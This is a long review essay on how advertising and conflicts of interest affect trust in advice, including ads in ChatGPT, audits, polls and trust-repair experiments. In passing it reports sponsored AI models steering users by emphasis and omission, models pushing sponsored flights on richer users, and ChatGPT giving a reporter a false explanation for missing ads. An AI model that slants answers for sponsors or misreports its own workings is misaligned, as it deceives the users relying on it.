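Suspicion about who funds research can also lead people to dismiss the evidence behind a warning. *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?* (Nurmi and Harman, 2021) analysed interviews with 38 Finnish parents who had refused some or all vaccines for their children. Many said they read scientific articles on vaccine safety, but they often dismissed these articles because drug companies pay for the research. One mother, Jenny, said that reading such studies "doesn't give me much [information]".

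Jenny had a point, because a company that sells a vaccine has a reason to report that it is safe, and some of the parents feared that companies publish only flattering results. A report that a vaccine is safe is the opposite of a warning, and a careful listener should discount reassurance from a seller. But if she discounts a study completely, she only returns to what she believed before she read it, with no new reason to think the vaccine dangerous. The parents often went further and concluded that, since impartial information was almost impossible to find, it was better to avoid vaccination. That leaves the child exposed to the disease, and the parents had no better evidence that this was safe.

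The parents' distrust extended well beyond the companies. Most of them criticised ties between the industry and health officials, pointing out that the national institute in charge of vaccination had received research money from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Many also had trouble trusting hospitals and individual doctors or nurses. Yet all of them still consulted medical professionals when they needed to. Several wanted more independent research, which suggests that they objected to who paid for the science rather than to science itself.

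A warning that seemed intended to sell a product had helped cause the damage. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009–2010, Finnish officials told the public that the flu was dangerous and that Pandemrix, a vaccine the country had bought from GlaxoSmithKline, was safe. The flu turned out to be less deadly than feared, and the vaccine increased the risk of narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. Some parents felt betrayed and accused the officials of scaremongering. The officials may have believed what they said, and so had something like the lawyer's knowledge bias, but parents who knew about the contract could easily suspect them of dishonesty.

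Money was only one of the parents' reasons. They mentioned side effects more often than distrust, and six had children with a serious illness that doctors had linked to vaccination. Many believed that measles or chickenpox would strengthen a child's immune system. Nurmi and Harman found their first participants through a Facebook group for vaccine sceptics, so the interviews can show how such parents reason but not how common that reasoning is.

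In a Finnish survey that Nurmi and Harman cite, 13% of respondents agreed that children get vaccines because it is profitable for the drug industry, but only about 1% of Finnish children under three have had none of the basic vaccines. The two figures describe different groups, and some parents refuse only certain vaccines, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most people who suspect a profit motive vaccinate their children anyway.

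### From doubting a warning to ignoring it

The gap between those figures is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures only what people think. Walster's students and Eagly's participants gave opinions about courts and rivers, and Slovic's respondents rated their own trust. None of them had to decide whether to act on a safety warning, for example by putting down a tablet or climbing off a ladder.

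When people trust an advisor less, they sometimes follow the advice less and sometimes follow it more. In the lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues, people trusted an advisor less after a disclosure but followed the advice more. When Smith and colleagues told people that a chatbot had tried to manipulate them, their intention to act on its advice fell by less than their rating of its accuracy. In the vaccine scandals, large falls in vaccination followed distrust.

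The difference is probably partly due to how hard each warning is to follow. The woman with the bath can easily use soap instead of vinegar, so she may as well do it even if she thinks the assistant is probably wrong. Not buying a sponsored ladder is nearly as easy. Stopping a medicine that works, or leaving home before a storm, is much harder, and a little distrust may be enough for a reluctant person to ignore the warning.

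Tang, Salvi, Zhuang and their colleagues all studied advertising in AI assistants, but none of their experiments made users suspect a commercial motive and then measured whether they heeded a safety warning. Smith and colleagues made people suspicious of an assistant, but not of a sponsor. Any claim about how many warnings advertising will cause people to ignore is therefore a guess.

An experimenter could test this by asking people to plan a household repair with an assistant, after half of them had read a news story saying that its maker sells recommendations. The assistant would give everyone warnings from each row of the table above, including some needless ones, and the experimenter would record whether people followed them, for example by taking the ladder out of their basket. Local discounting would make people less likely to follow only the warnings that sell something, while global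 distrust would make them less likely to follow any warning, including the one about bleach. People who reason like Eagly's participants might even become more willing to give up the ladder, because they would know from the news story that this warning cost the company money. The needless warnings would show whether suspicious users had become better at telling good warnings from bad or were just ignoring warnings in general.

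### AI companies' warnings about AI

AI companies also warn the public about their own technology, and people disagree about who gains. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for laws that would require independent audits, impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next, and let the government block training or releases. Such rules would slow Anthropic down and cost it money, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the company had already delayed training its next model by six weeks. This makes the warning seem to go against Anthropic's interest. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance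 and small ones can't. A slowdown can also suit whoever is ahead, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for one in September. Others suspect that companies talk of danger to advertise how powerful their products are. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no stake in those companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously whatever one thinks of Amodei's motives, but it is little help in judging who would profit from his proposed rules or which rules would be fair to smaller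 companies.

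## Surveys and deployed assistants that carry advertising

Most of the chatbots in these experiments were built only for the research. Since February 2026, OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users. There is still little public evidence of how this has affected people's trust, but some surveys, interviews and audits cover assistants in public use.

### Where the advertisements are

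OpenAI shows advertisements to adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements are labelled and appear one at a time below the answer. The company is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. It says it shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and none near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. Free users can switch advertising off if they accept fewer messages a day and give up features such as image generation.

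Which advertisement appears depends largely on the topic of the conversation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, gives the example of someone who wants help choosing a mattress. On a free account, the woman with the bad back could well see a mattress advertisement under her answer, but under OpenAI's rules she should not see one beside the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin.

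Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. It started in the United States and had launched in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). Some subjects attract far more advertising than others. Among people in the United States using ChatGPT on a desktop computer, video gaming chats were the most likely to carry ads, at 47% (Southern, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, 2026).

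Google sells ads in the AI features of its search engine but not yet in Gemini, its separate assistant. In December 2025 its advertising chief said there were no current plans to change that. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 Google was hiring an engineering director to build advertising into Gemini. The job listing describes models that combine clues from several messages to detect when a user may be about to buy something. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) describes the same plan. The trade site that published that article reported on the same day that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion.

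Microsoft has carried advertisements in Copilot since September 2023, when the assistant was still called Bing Chat, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced them in November 2024 and later pulled back. Quartz quotes Perplexity executives as fearing that advertisements would make users "start doubting everything". That is a fair description of global distrust, though the executives seem to have been expressing a worry rather than reporting a measured effect. Anthropic has kept its assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

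### Advertisements beside questions about health

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes a test in which the software company SE Ranking put 50,006 questions with a commercial purpose to ChatGPT on one day in July. SE Ranking sells a tool for tracking advertisements in ChatGPT, so it gains if businesses think they are important. The table compares the results with those of an earlier test that put the same questions to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine.

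| Subject of the question | ChatGPT showed an advertisement | AI Mode showed an advertisement | ChatGPT advertisements unrelated to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 28.7% | 2.6% | 5% |
| News and politics | 28.8% | 6.8% | 54% |
| Travel | 15.0% | 50.4% | 4% |
| Relationships | 12.8% | 29.8% | 51% |
| All 20 subjects | 25.9% | 29.5% | 14% |

The first two rows may not breach OpenAI's rule on sensitive topics, though they appear to. Many of the questions under news and politics were about newspaper subscriptions. OpenAI has also narrowed its wording on health. In February, it ruled out advertisements near "health", but its later help page uses "personal health" and allows some health companies to advertise.

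Questions about personal health are hard to separate from other questions. Someone who asks for the best mattress for a bad back is shopping, but is also describing a medical problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* expresses doubt that a language model can reliably pick out the sensitive questions among the billions it receives. Nearly all the advertisements under healthcare questions were related to the question, so most of these advertisers probably had a stake in the subject. In the economists' models, such a stake gives a listener the most reason to extend her doubts from the product to the medical answer, provided the advertiser can affect the answer.

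### The promise that answers stay independent

OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the model, that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses, and that ChatGPT can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it. If this is true, the mattress company's money gives the woman no reason to doubt the drug warning.

But she has no way of checking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that users can't see how OpenAI trains its models, so they can't tell whether it has tilted the answers slightly towards some product. She can't rely on ChatGPT to tell her either. When a reporter from AdExchanger, a trade publication, asked why no advertisements were appearing, ChatGPT gave the reporter's use of a web browser as the reason. OpenAI said that explanation was wrong.

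In SE Ranking's external test of ChatGPT, Deda found that the assistant cited the advertiser's website in 3.6% of the answers that had an advertisement below them, and mentioned the brand in 4.4%. Even if advertisers had paid for every one of those mentions, this would have affected fewer than one in twenty of these answers. But an answer can favour an advertiser without naming it, for example by leaving out a risk or a cheaper rival. In experiments, sponsored models steered people largely through emphasis and omission.

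Anthropic objects mostly to what advertising does to a company over time. According to Quartz's summary of its position, even well-behaved advertisements create pressure to maximise engagement (how much people use the product), and the most engaging assistant is not necessarily the most useful. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent. The argument still has some force, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement, whereas a subscriber pays the same fee for ten questions as for a thousand. But a subscription business also has reason to please people, because it needs them to renew.

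Anthropic also profits from making the argument. In February it ran Super Bowl commercials in which a chatbot answered people's sincere questions by trying to sell them things. One man asked how to talk to his mother and got a pitch for a dating site. In the days after the game, Claude rose from 41st to 7th place in Apple's American app store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials "clearly dishonest", and they did show sales talk inside the chatbot's answers, which OpenAI says it doesn't allow. Viewers who took the commercials literally would have suspected ChatGPT of doing this, though there was no evidence that it did.

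Promises from either OpenAI or Anthropic about future advertising deserve some doubt. Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and OpenAI announced it less than two years later. Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses on where to advertise, expects Anthropic to change its mind eventually too, because the cost of running these models keeps pushing companies to find other sources of revenue.

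### Who sees the advertisements

ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no advertising, so the people who see ads are already mainly those who can't or won't pay. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an analysis for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, examines which of the remaining users see them. It draws on an audit that the three carried out with Ro Encarnación. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the audit in more detail.

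The researchers set up 91 simulated accounts to resemble people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and ethnic make-ups. In more than 127,000 conversations, these accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about three advertisements per hundred conversations. The rate was far higher in the SE Ranking test, presumably because that test used only commercial questions.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. If the pattern holds across the range, the odds for an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood were a little over a third of those for an account from a $50,000 neighbourhood. Because 0.98 is rounded, the true fraction could be anywhere from 28% to 47%. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they warn that they had too few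 accounts to rule one out.

The audit doesn't show why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted advertisements. The pattern is nearly the reverse of that in the flight-booking tests, where models pushed the sponsored flight more often on richer users. In those tests, however, the model made the recommendation itself, while the advertisements in the audit were clearly separate from the answers.

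If advertisements make people doubt an assistant's other answers, the damage will be greatest among people on free accounts, and perhaps among the poorer users of those accounts. Some of them may also find it harder to get a second opinion from a professional.

### Worry in polls, and use in practice

In February 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,085 American adults about the plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reports that 63% agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less, 27% of them strongly, while 24% disagreed. The figures come from Ipsos's own Consumer Tracker, and Search Engine Journal names no outside client.

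Forrester got a seemingly opposite result in the same month. It polled 409 users of AI assistants and similar services in the United States, Britain and Canada, and 83% said they would keep using free versions after ads arrived. Another 6%, about 25 people, said they would move to a paid plan. Forrester drew the sample from its own online panel and did not weight it to match any country's population.

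On 26 March, six weeks after the test began, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users were dismissing the advertisements. It did not say what those metrics were or publish any figures, and it had an obvious interest in the result.

The two polls are compatible. If they had questioned the same people, at least 46% would have said both that they would trust the assistant less and that they would keep using it (63 + 83 − 100 = 46). The woman with the mattress could reasonably trust ChatGPT less and still use it about as much, for example by asking it for recipes every day but checking its medical answers with a pharmacist.

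The wording of the Ipsos question also encourages worry, because respondents had to imagine advertisements and then agree or disagree that trust would suffer, and it is easy to agree. Many had little experience to draw on, since only just over half of American adults had ever tried an AI search tool. They may have pictured products slipped into a chatbot's answers, as in Anthropic's commercials, rather than advertisements in a labelled box underneath. When Zhuang and colleagues placed real advertisements around a chatbot's answers, users' trust did not fall.

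So the poll is better evidence of what people think of advertising than of how they would react to it. The Forrester figure is a prediction too, because the poll closed on 9 February, the day the test started. The later revenue growth fits the prediction that most users would stay, but it mostly reflects how much companies will pay to reach them.

OpenAI's statement may be accurate even if advertisements have reduced trust in answers on unrelated subjects. Suppose 80% of users trust ChatGPT's answers on each subject, 5% of conversations are about health, and advertisements under shopping answers cut trust in the health answers to 70%. Global distrust would produce this kind of fall, but the overall figure would drop only to 79.5%, which a company could easily describe as no impact.

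Average trust can also rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 80 of 100 users trust the assistant. Advertising makes 5 of them stop trusting it, and they quit along with 5 who never trusted it. Of the 90 who remain, 75 trust it, so the share has risen from 80% to 83%, although nobody trusts it more than before. OpenAI could separate such effects better than anyone, since it knows who has seen advertisements and what they were asking about at the time.

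### Trust by topic

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults how far they trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on different subjects. Each person rated two of six subjects, chosen at random. The survey took place in December 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertising, and did not mention advertising. Its results are therefore a baseline, and repeating the survey could show on which subjects trust has changed.

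The share who trusted chatbots at least somewhat was 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections, but only 38% for advice on personal relationships. The first five figures are close together even though the subjects differ widely, so many people may be relying on a general impression of chatbots except where the advice is personal.

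People trusted chatbots less than online search on all six subjects. Search engines have carried advertisements for more than two decades, so advertising doesn't have to ruin trust in a source of information. The comparison is not quite fair to assistants, because a search engine lists sources for people to choose from, while an assistant gives one answer in its own words.

Regular users' odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times those of other people. They may trust the technology because it has served them well, or use it because they already trusted it. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 93% of the sample had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC found that 58% of people in Britain had done so, so the true levels of trust are probably somewhat lower than in the sample.

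### Suspicions carried over from search engines

Interviews can reveal details that survey percentages can't, such as what makes people suspect payment. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people, mostly students in London, use Copilot in Microsoft's web browser. Participants thought aloud as they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

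Most participants thought of Copilot as a clever search engine and applied the caution they had learned from search engines and social media. Many wondered whether companies had paid to have their websites cited. One participant knew that businesses could sponsor their place in Google's results, did not know whether they could do the same in Copilot, and "wouldn't be surprised". Nobody had told the participants about any payment, but the interviewers did ask why Copilot had chosen those links, which may have suggested the idea to some of them.

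The suspicion often arose when participants couldn't explain a result that seemed odd. Such a result may be an error, so an assistant that makes mistakes could get a reputation for taking money. But a paid recommendation that looks sensible would arouse no suspicion, much as in the bookshop experiment.

Participants were much more relaxed about links to Microsoft's own pages. Many assumed that the company had programmed Copilot to favour them, and one called this "just basic business". Yet Microsoft gains from these links as an advertiser would from paid ones, and both kinds are equally bad for a user looking for the best source. Hidden payment by outsiders seems to have bothered people more than self-interest itself.

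Their doubts did not stop them from believing what Copilot told them about food and health. On matters of fact, they took the presence of a citation as a sign that the answer was sound, and mostly did not open it. One participant who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme opened the citation and found a training course on how to talk to people in distress, named after a mnemonic that includes the word "thyme". The participant was confused but still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical.

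This is the closest anyone has come to observing local discounting in an assistant that people use. In a single session, the same people suspected a financial motive behind some links and accepted health information. But the sample was small and young, the answers had little consequence for the participants, and Seymour and colleagues did not measure how much each person trusted each answer. Participants may have accepted the health information out of laziness, rather than because they had considered who might profit from it.

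Participants' trust also seemed to depend little on which company made the assistant. They talked about ChatGPT and Copilot in much the same way, although they had used Microsoft's other software for years and none of OpenAI's. If most users are like this, a company's good reputation will do little to protect trust in its assistant once it carries advertisements, and a rival that refuses advertisements may get little credit for it.

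## Tests of what restores calibrated trust

A company gains little by refusing advertisements if users give it little credit for doing so. Users need help identifying which advisors, and which pieces of advice, deserve their trust. Researchers have tested remedies ranging from apologies to legal liability, but many studies measured only whether trust rose or fell, not whether it became better calibrated.

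### Measuring the gap

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 pieces of advice, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad because a sponsor paid for them. At first she accepts 80% of the good advice and 60% of the bad. The 20-percentage-point gap between those rates is a simple measure of how well she tells good advice from bad. The table shows what three remedies might do.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Right choices | Gap |
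|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 56 (80%) | 18 (60%) | 68 | 20 points |
| General warning about AI | 28 (40%) | 6 (20%) | 52 | 20 points |
| Well-worded apology | 63 (90%) | 21 (70%) | 72 | 20 points |
| Accurate labels on the paid advice | 56 (80%) | 6 (20%) | 80 | 60 points |

The warning lowers her trust and the apology raises it, but neither helps her tell good advice from bad. The apology leads to four more right choices only because most of this assistant's advice is good.

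Few of the experiments on repairing trust gave people both good and bad advice, so their results mostly show how a remedy changes people's overall level of trust.

### Apologies and denials

The simplest remedy is a verbal response, such as an apology or a denial. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter raised an accusation that the applicant had filed a return understating a client's income in her last job. In one version she was accused of doing so because she didn't know the tax rules, and in another of doing so on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

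The accusation alone was very damaging, even though the recruiter had no proof. In a pilot study with other students, the accusation of deliberate misfiling lowered the applicant's average integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14 out of 7.

An apology generally worked better than a denial at restoring trust when the charge was ignorance, and a denial worked better when the charge was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a lie is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a mistake is of incompetence. An able accountant can make a mistake and admit it, but one who admits to deliberate fraud gives people strong evidence that she is dishonest.

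In the second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read a ruling from the state accounting board, which found the applicant guilty or innocent. The table gives the average integrity ratings when the charge was deliberate misfiling.

| | She had apologised | She had denied it |
|---|---|---|
| No ruling (first experiment) | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Ruled guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Ruled innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

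Without a ruling, the denial raised the applicant's score by about 1.7 points. It would have helped a guilty applicant as much as an innocent one, because the students saw the same recording either way. The ruling let them tell the two apart. Among applicants who had denied the charge, the innocent one scored 2.58 points higher than the guilty one.

The ruling didn't do much to discourage lying, though. The guilty applicant who had lied got about the same integrity rating as the one who had confessed. Students were less willing to hire the liar (2.82 against 4.07), but on most other measures lying lowered her ratings little or not at all. Kim and colleagues suggest that managers may need to reward honesty or punish lies more than they instinctively do.

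An AI company would also have some choice about what to apologise for. The tax return in these experiments was equally wrong in every version, but the applicant scored 5.32 for integrity when she apologised for not knowing the rules, almost twice her score when she apologised for doing it on purpose. A company caught favouring a sponsor therefore has a strong reason to call the problem a bug and apologise for that. Users would have trouble checking, since a bias towards one mattress looks the same whether a bug or a sponsorship contract caused it.

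The participants were students judging an applicant they didn't know and saw only on a screen. Their trust recovered only partly, whatever the applicant said. People who have used an assistant for years might forgive more, or they might feel more betrayed.

### Promises after a lie

Later behaviour can confirm a promise but not an apology. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment in which 262 people played a trust game for money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing it tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back.

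The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Half of the participants also received handwritten lies before the first two rounds, such as an offer to return $12. Before the third round, each participant received an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, both, or neither.

When the partner had been selfish but had not lied, a promise raised the share of people who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. When the partner had also lied, the same promise raised it by only about 7. The apology made no reliable difference in either case. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that the apology was short, offered no compensation and didn't mention the lies, so a better one might have done more.

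The promise's effect had faded by the sixth round, when people who had seen the partner return $9 each time trusted about as much without a promise as with one. The effect of the lies lasted longer. In the sixth round, people who had been lied to and had received no promise or apology were still 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money than people who had seen the same behaviour without the lies.

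Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but their seven-round game is too short to show this. They estimate a long-run loss of 37 points by extending a curve beyond the data, and the margin of error runs from about 4 points to 70.

Every partner in this game kept the promise, so the experiment can't show whether people would have recognized a false one. The lies before the second round suggest they wouldn't have. People who received these lies were about 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in that round, even though the same partner had broken the same kind of promise a round earlier.

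The game also made trust unusually easy to recover, because participants learned after each round what the partner would have returned, even if they had kept their money. Someone who stops taking an assistant's advice gets no such feedback. The woman with the mattress decided to ignore the assistant's medical answers, so she doesn't find out that the next ten were right.

### Making the advisor pay for bad advice

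Another way to bring trust into line with reliability is to make the advisor more reliable instead of trying to change the listener's trust. In the market experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, requiring sellers to solve the customer's problem (liability) improved their reliability far more than letting customers see which treatment they had received (verifiability). The table gives the figures.

| Rule | Customers who bought | Share of possible gains achieved | Customer's average earnings |
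|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 2.37 |

Without liability, customers would have earned more by staying out of the market, so the 45% or 50% who bought trusted too much. With liability, far more customers bought, and they were right to. Their trust became better calibrated even though they were no better at spotting a dishonest seller.

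Sellers were still dishonest under liability alone. When they gave the cheap treatment to a customer who needed only that, they charged for the expensive one 75% of the time. But liability prevented the one kind of cheating that ruined the market, which was giving the cheap treatment to customers who needed the expensive one. It also raised the average price that customers accepted for the expensive treatment from 7.28 to 8.00.

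Reputation and competition helped much less than one might hope. When customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, with no other safeguard, the share of customers who bought rose from 45% to 63%, but the market didn't become reliably more efficient. About a quarter of sellers in the market without safeguards always gave the right treatment, so there were honest sellers to find. But half of all problems were small enough for the cheap treatment to solve, so a customer could deal with a cheat several times before noticing.

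Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. If the same is true of assistants, competition between their makers will make them cheaper and more popular without making their advice more honest.

The experiment also contains a small example of distrust spilling over from one seller to the next. In the markets without liability where customers couldn't recognise sellers, 57% bought again in the round after a seller had solved their problem, compared with 32% after a seller had left it unsolved. Their distrust of the next seller was reasonable, because they couldn't tell sellers apart.

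Liability would be harder to enforce for an AI assistant than in this game, where the experimenters knew every customer's problem. A court would have to decide whether a user needed the expensive mattress. It could more easily judge whether an assistant missed a drug interaction, because reference books list known interactions, so liability may suit safety warnings better than shopping advice.

### Taking the commission away

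Governments can also remove the conflict of interest itself. Britain banned commissions on new retail investment advice at the end of 2012. The Netherlands banned them for many financial products in January 2013, and Australia made a similar ban compulsory that July. Advisers in these countries must now charge clients openly for much of the advice that product providers used to pay for.

Some clients didn't want to pay, or had too little money to interest an adviser. In 2016, a review by Britain's Treasury and financial regulator concluded that advice had improved but that many people with modest savings couldn't get it at a price they would accept. The ban on commissions may not be the only reason, because Britain raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time.

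A ban on one kind of payment also leaves advisers free to exploit another. In 2019 an Australian royal commission reported that large financial firms had charged customers for advice they never provided. A client who can't judge advice may not notice that she is paying an annual fee without receiving any.

These bans changed what advisers stood to gain, so they provide little evidence about whether clients became better at judging advice. Their main lesson for AI assistants concerns access, because advertising helps pay for free plans and a ban would probably leave some users with a worse assistant or none. Whether those users would be better off depends on how much advertising distorts the answers, and so far there is little sign that labelled advertisements below an answer distort it at all.

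### Penalties that a company volunteers for

An advisor who has lost people's trust can offer to accept a penalty if they do the same thing again. In experiments published in 2005 by the psychologists Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe, an organisation that had caused harm regained more trust when it volunteered for monitoring and penalties than when it was forced to accept them.

Suppose an AI company offers to pay $100 million if an outside auditor ever finds a hidden advertisement in its answers, and the offer would attract customers worth $10 million. An honest company faces perhaps a 1% chance that the auditor accuses it by mistake, so the offer costs it $1 million on average and is worth making. A company that does hide advertisements faces, say, a 50% chance of having to pay, for an average cost of $50 million, so it doesn't make the offer. Whether a company makes the offer is therefore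 evidence of its honesty. An apology is weaker evidence because a dishonest company can make one as easily as an honest company can.

If a regulator imposes the penalty on every company, users can no longer tell the companies apart in this way. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result: binding contracts hindered the growth of trust because people credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. But the woman asking about ibuprofen needs a correct answer more than a good opinion of the company, so if a compulsory penalty makes the answer more reliable, it helps her even if she thinks the company would cheat without it.

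### Second opinions

People who suspect an advisor often seek a second opinion. In 2015, Sah and Loewenstein tested how this affects the first advisor. In four experiments, advisors with a conflict of interest thought more about their own profit and gave more biased advice when they knew the client could get a second opinion. Their advice was even more biased when they knew the second opinion was poor. It was less biased when the second opinion was both good and easy to get, and also when they risked losing the client or looking bad by comparison.

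The mere availability of other assistants may therefore do little to keep an AI company honest. The company knows that users get a poor second opinion if they can only compare its answers with those of another chatbot that carries similar advertising. However, Sah and Loewenstein studied human advisors. Language models don't lose clients, so any effect would have to come through the people who train and instruct them.

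### Letting people choose their algorithm

One remedy for a biased recommender is to let people switch to a better one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell which is better. The 284 American participants chose from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by the participant's taste for risk, which Schleef had measured beforehand. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. Participants made ten choices with each, knowing them only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2.

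Participants adjusted their choices sensibly, taking the top lottery 44.6% of the time when the ranking served only them and 21.3% when it also served the platform. The biased lists still cost them about $0.70 in expected winnings per choice, partly because the best lotteries could be far down the list or missing from it.

Participants then received a dollar that they could spend to improve their chances of getting one algorithm or the other for the last ten choices. On average they paid $0.14 towards the better one. The amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much the better algorithm had helped them.

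The bid that maximised winnings was zero, so the $0.14 is not a sign of good judgment. Going from even odds to certainty cost the whole dollar, which was worthwhile only if the two algorithms differed in value by more than $2. They never did, whatever a participant's attitude to risk. Participants took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm, so they were probably not paying to save time or effort.

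So people in Schleef's study could judge the lotteries, whose odds were on the screen, better than they could judge the algorithm that ranked them. Users of an assistant are worse off because they often can't judge the items either. A choice of assistants with different sponsors would mainly help users who already know which one to pick. But Schleef didn't tell participants what the algorithms were for, and a plain description might have improved their choices.

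### Notices that AI can make mistakes

AI companies warn users about errors with a line of small print. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this disclaimer with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the disclaimer beneath a simulated chat. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and some groups also read why models produce such errors. Everyone then saw the same five conversations about health and answered questions about trust.

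The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Trust fell on every part of the scale, including willingness to follow the advice and willingness to share personal details. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, and the explanations of how errors arise made no clear difference.

Participants also rated their confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health questions. The average was 3.97 with the disclaimer alone and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. Although the warnings had made people more doubtful, they had not made them feel more confident in making that decision.

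Someone who has just learned how models fail may become better at judging answers but feel less confident. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask participants to sort good answers from bad ones, so their results are consistent with the general warning in the table but can't confirm it.

Some results suggest that the doubt was selective. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but had no detectable effect on the preference for a chatbot as company for someone lonely. People who knew more about AI also reported more confidence after the cards than similar people who saw only the disclaimer. If chatbots are riskier for medical questions than for company, some participants moved in the right direction. But someone with a serious mental illness might consider company the riskier use.

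*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a much smaller study, tested whether a disclaimer's placement matters. Fifty-two people rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Placement made no reliable difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the bold one. Many participants were apparently rating something else, so the ratings are weak evidence of the disclaimer's influence.

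In written comments, some of Todkar's participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more. This resembles the effect of the blogger's disclosure, but with so few people the evidence is only tentative.

Both studies concerned errors, and neither mentioned money. A notice that a model can be wrong gives users no reason to distrust a sponsored answer more than any other. It may even give the company an excuse, since a user who notices that the model favours one mattress may put this down to the mistakes the notice warned about.

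### Which remedies have been tried on AI users

| Remedy | Tested on people dealing with AI? | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising kept apart from answers | Partly | No loss of overall trust |
| Outside audits of answers | No | An official ruling helped people judge a job applicant |
| No advertising on safety topics | No | |
| Stating who gains | Yes | Large benefit in a market game, little from labels on books |
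| General disclaimers and risk messages | Yes | Fuller risk messages lowered trust, with no measure of discrimination |

A careful user has less to doubt when an assistant keeps advertising separate from its answers, so people should trust it more than one that mixes the two. Zhuang and colleagues found no loss of trust from separate advertising, but they didn't test whether people trust the first kind of assistant more than the second. People who don't recognise the advertisements inside answers might well trust both equally.

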